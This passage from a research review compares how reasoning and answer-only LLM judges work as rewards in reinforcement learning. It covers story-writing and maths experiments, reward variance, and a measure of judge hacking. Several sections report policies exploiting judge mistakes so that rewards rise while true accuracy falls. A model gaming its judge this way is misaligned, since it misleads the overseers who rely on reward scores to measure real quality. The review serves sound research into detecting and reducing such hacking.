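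A high gold rating doesn't necessarily mean good writing here either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line.

Raychev and colleagues also had a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare stories from the policies at their peaks. It chose the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. That policy won 17 of 40 comparisons with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter ones. This check is inconclusive about which policy writes better. But the gold ratings imply about 60 wins out of 80 in these two settings, so much of the policy's lead in those ratings may reflect preferences specific to the gold judge. No human raters compared the stories.

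### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments share a basic design but differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the reasoning judges | Distillation from the gold judge, then GRPO; GRPO alone as a variant | GRPO alone |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it scores | Answer-only Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on Reddit votes |
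| Reward for the policy | Mostly scores from 0 to 9 | Choices between two stories |
| Policy optimizer | GRPO | Online DPO |
| Domain | General requests | Short stories |

The source of the traces probably matters most. None of the reasoning judges in Raychev and colleagues' study learned from the gold judge's reasoning, because that gold judge writes none. Their closest counterparts in Liu and colleagues' study are the reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone. The gold judge in that study also came to rate the policies trained with those judges lower. The two studies don't contradict each other about distilled reasoning judges, because only Liu and colleagues tested any.

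The format of the gold judge may explain the rest. A distilled reasoning judge reaches its score much as gpt-oss-120b does, while an answer-only judge works more like the answer-only gold judge. In each study, the small judges that most resembled the gold judge trained the policies it rated highest. These judges may continue to agree with the gold judge on unfamiliar answers, where other judges stop agreeing with it. Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that their gold judge and answer-only judges share preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models.

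This explanation is an inference, because neither study changed the gold judge's format while holding everything else fixed. A direct test would use the same prompts and optimizer with two gold judges, one that reasons and one that doesn't, and have people rate the final answers.

The optimizer and training length may also have contributed, particularly to answer-only judges' better results on stories. Raychev and colleagues' main runs lasted about 460 steps, in which each policy wrote roughly 177,000 stories. The longest runs in Liu and colleagues' study produced at least 1.2 million answers, which gave the policies more chances to find the judges' mistakes. Pairwise choices are a less likely cause, because the answer-only judge also failed in Liu and colleagues' pairwise experiment.

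The domain could matter too. A judge can check little when predicting which stories Reddit readers will prefer, so a trace can more easily include arguments that fit the training labels but fail on new stories.

### Accuracy and usefulness as a reward

Other experiments confirm that accuracy on fixed data poorly predicts how well a judge trains a policy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B, used as a judge without further training, with the 32-billion-parameter version of Reward Reasoning Model. Their scores were within a point of each other on three benchmarks, with 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example. Each judge then trained a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. Both policies earned steadily rising rewards, but on tests of science, code, instruction following and general tasks, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the other's performance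 collapsed.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' reasoning. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation, and found unsound reasoning behind 59% of Reward Reasoning Model's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A judge that picks the better answer because of its bullet points will reward a policy for adding bullet points. This fits the earlier result that rewarding a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts led to a better policy for creative writing. But the two judges also differ in size and training, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of their reasoning.

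By the same measure, gpt-oss-120b gave unsound reasons for 38% of its correct verdicts, so it is a questionable gold standard even for judges that copy it well.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, reports a similar lack of correlation. It lists eight reward models that scored between 55.5% and 68.5% on the benchmark. The policies trained with them using PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO, all scored between 59.5% and 60.7% on other tests. The policy trained with the least accurate reward model scored highest, though differences that small may be noise.

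One reason is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how far apart the scores are. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards over the answers that a policy is likely to write:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

If a judge gives nearly the same score to all likely answers, the policy learns slowly, even when the judge ranks every answer correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the judge's scores raised to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. They conclude that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one. The best judge also depends on the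 policy, since the same judge may give widely spread scores to one model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

A judge that scores in whole numbers on a ten-point scale is likely to produce ties. If eight answers all get a 7, GRPO gets no training signal from them. Liu and colleagues therefore used the judge's expected score as the reward. A judge that assigns 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8 gives a reward of 7.4, so answers with the same most likely score can earn different rewards.

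Converting a pairwise judge's verdicts into scores can also lose information. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a scalar model and a generative judge from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the same labels. The generative judge was much better at ranking answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of this advantage disappeared when the two models were used to train policies.

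The usual way to turn the judge's verdict into a reward is to have it compare each new answer with a reference answer, then use the probability it assigns to the new answer's letter. After a long trace, this probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1. If the policy writes four answers that all beat the reference, each earns a reward of about 1, even if one is much better than the rest.

Wang and colleagues instead compare the new answers with each other and count each answer's wins. If the four answers have a clear order, they earn 3, 2, 1 and 0. When the verdicts are circular, the program drops those with the least support among repeated samples. Ranking rewards raised the policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard-V2. Language models grade both benchmarks, so these gains have the same weakness as any gold-judge score.

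Differences in how verdicts are converted into rewards may explain some cases in which an accurate judge provides a mediocre reward. They can't explain the results of Liu and colleagues' pairwise experiment, where the reward was calculated by counting wins for both judges, but only the policy trained with the reasoning judge did well.

### The strength of the judge and the gap to the policy

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can measure a policy's quality without a gold judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The reward kept rising, but the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then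 fell, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge.

Adding a critic helped. The same policy also learned to argue against its own solutions, and the judge read these criticisms before voting. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. A policy rewarded for truly correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the criticisms because otherwise the critic soon won almost every time.

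They expect such problems to be worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether the speed and extent of the problem depend on this gap or on the judge's own ability. The October study tested 12 combinations of policy and judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The judges were frozen language models that answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning or a reference solution.

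The table shows results for the smaller policy on problems held out from training. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that a judge scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one.

| Judge | AUC | Solutions the judge accepts, start and step 150 (%) | Solutions that are correct, start and step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68, 100 | 33, 9 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 62, 100 | 33, 2 |
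| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60, 91 | 33, 11 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 59, 94 | 33, 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60, 88 | 33, 30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57, 91 | 33, 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47, 58 | 33, 33 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12. As a control, Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards were the reason it gained less under them. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges alone. The control result doesn't explain the steep losses under the weakest judges.

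To compare judges with different starting points, Wang measured how many of the wrong solutions that a judge would originally have rejected it came to accept. If $f_0$ is the share of wrong solutions accepted before training and $f$ the share later on, the measure is

$$h=\frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0}$$

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, $f$ rose from 0.27 to 0.86, so $h$ was about 0.81. Across the 12 combinations, $h$ late in training had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so better judges accepted fewer additional wrong solutions. The correlation between $h$ and the gap between judge and policy was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval includes zero.

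These figures favour the judge's own ability as the explanation, but they aren't conclusive. The interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero, and the combinations aren't independent because they share judges and policies.

Wang also chose two pairs of judge-policy combinations in advance to test whether the judge's lead over the policy determined how soon $h$ reached 0.5. In one pair, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy. If the lead determined the speed, $h$ should have taken at least as long to reach 0.5 with the 3-billion-parameter judge. Instead, it took about 3.5 times less time. The other pair's result was in the same direction.

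A judge's size alone doesn't reliably predict its resistance. Within each model family, the larger judge was more resistant, but among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, $h$ levelled off at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

The study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy, the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. None of the judges wrote a reasoning trace, so the results also don't show whether reasoning would have made them harder to mislead.
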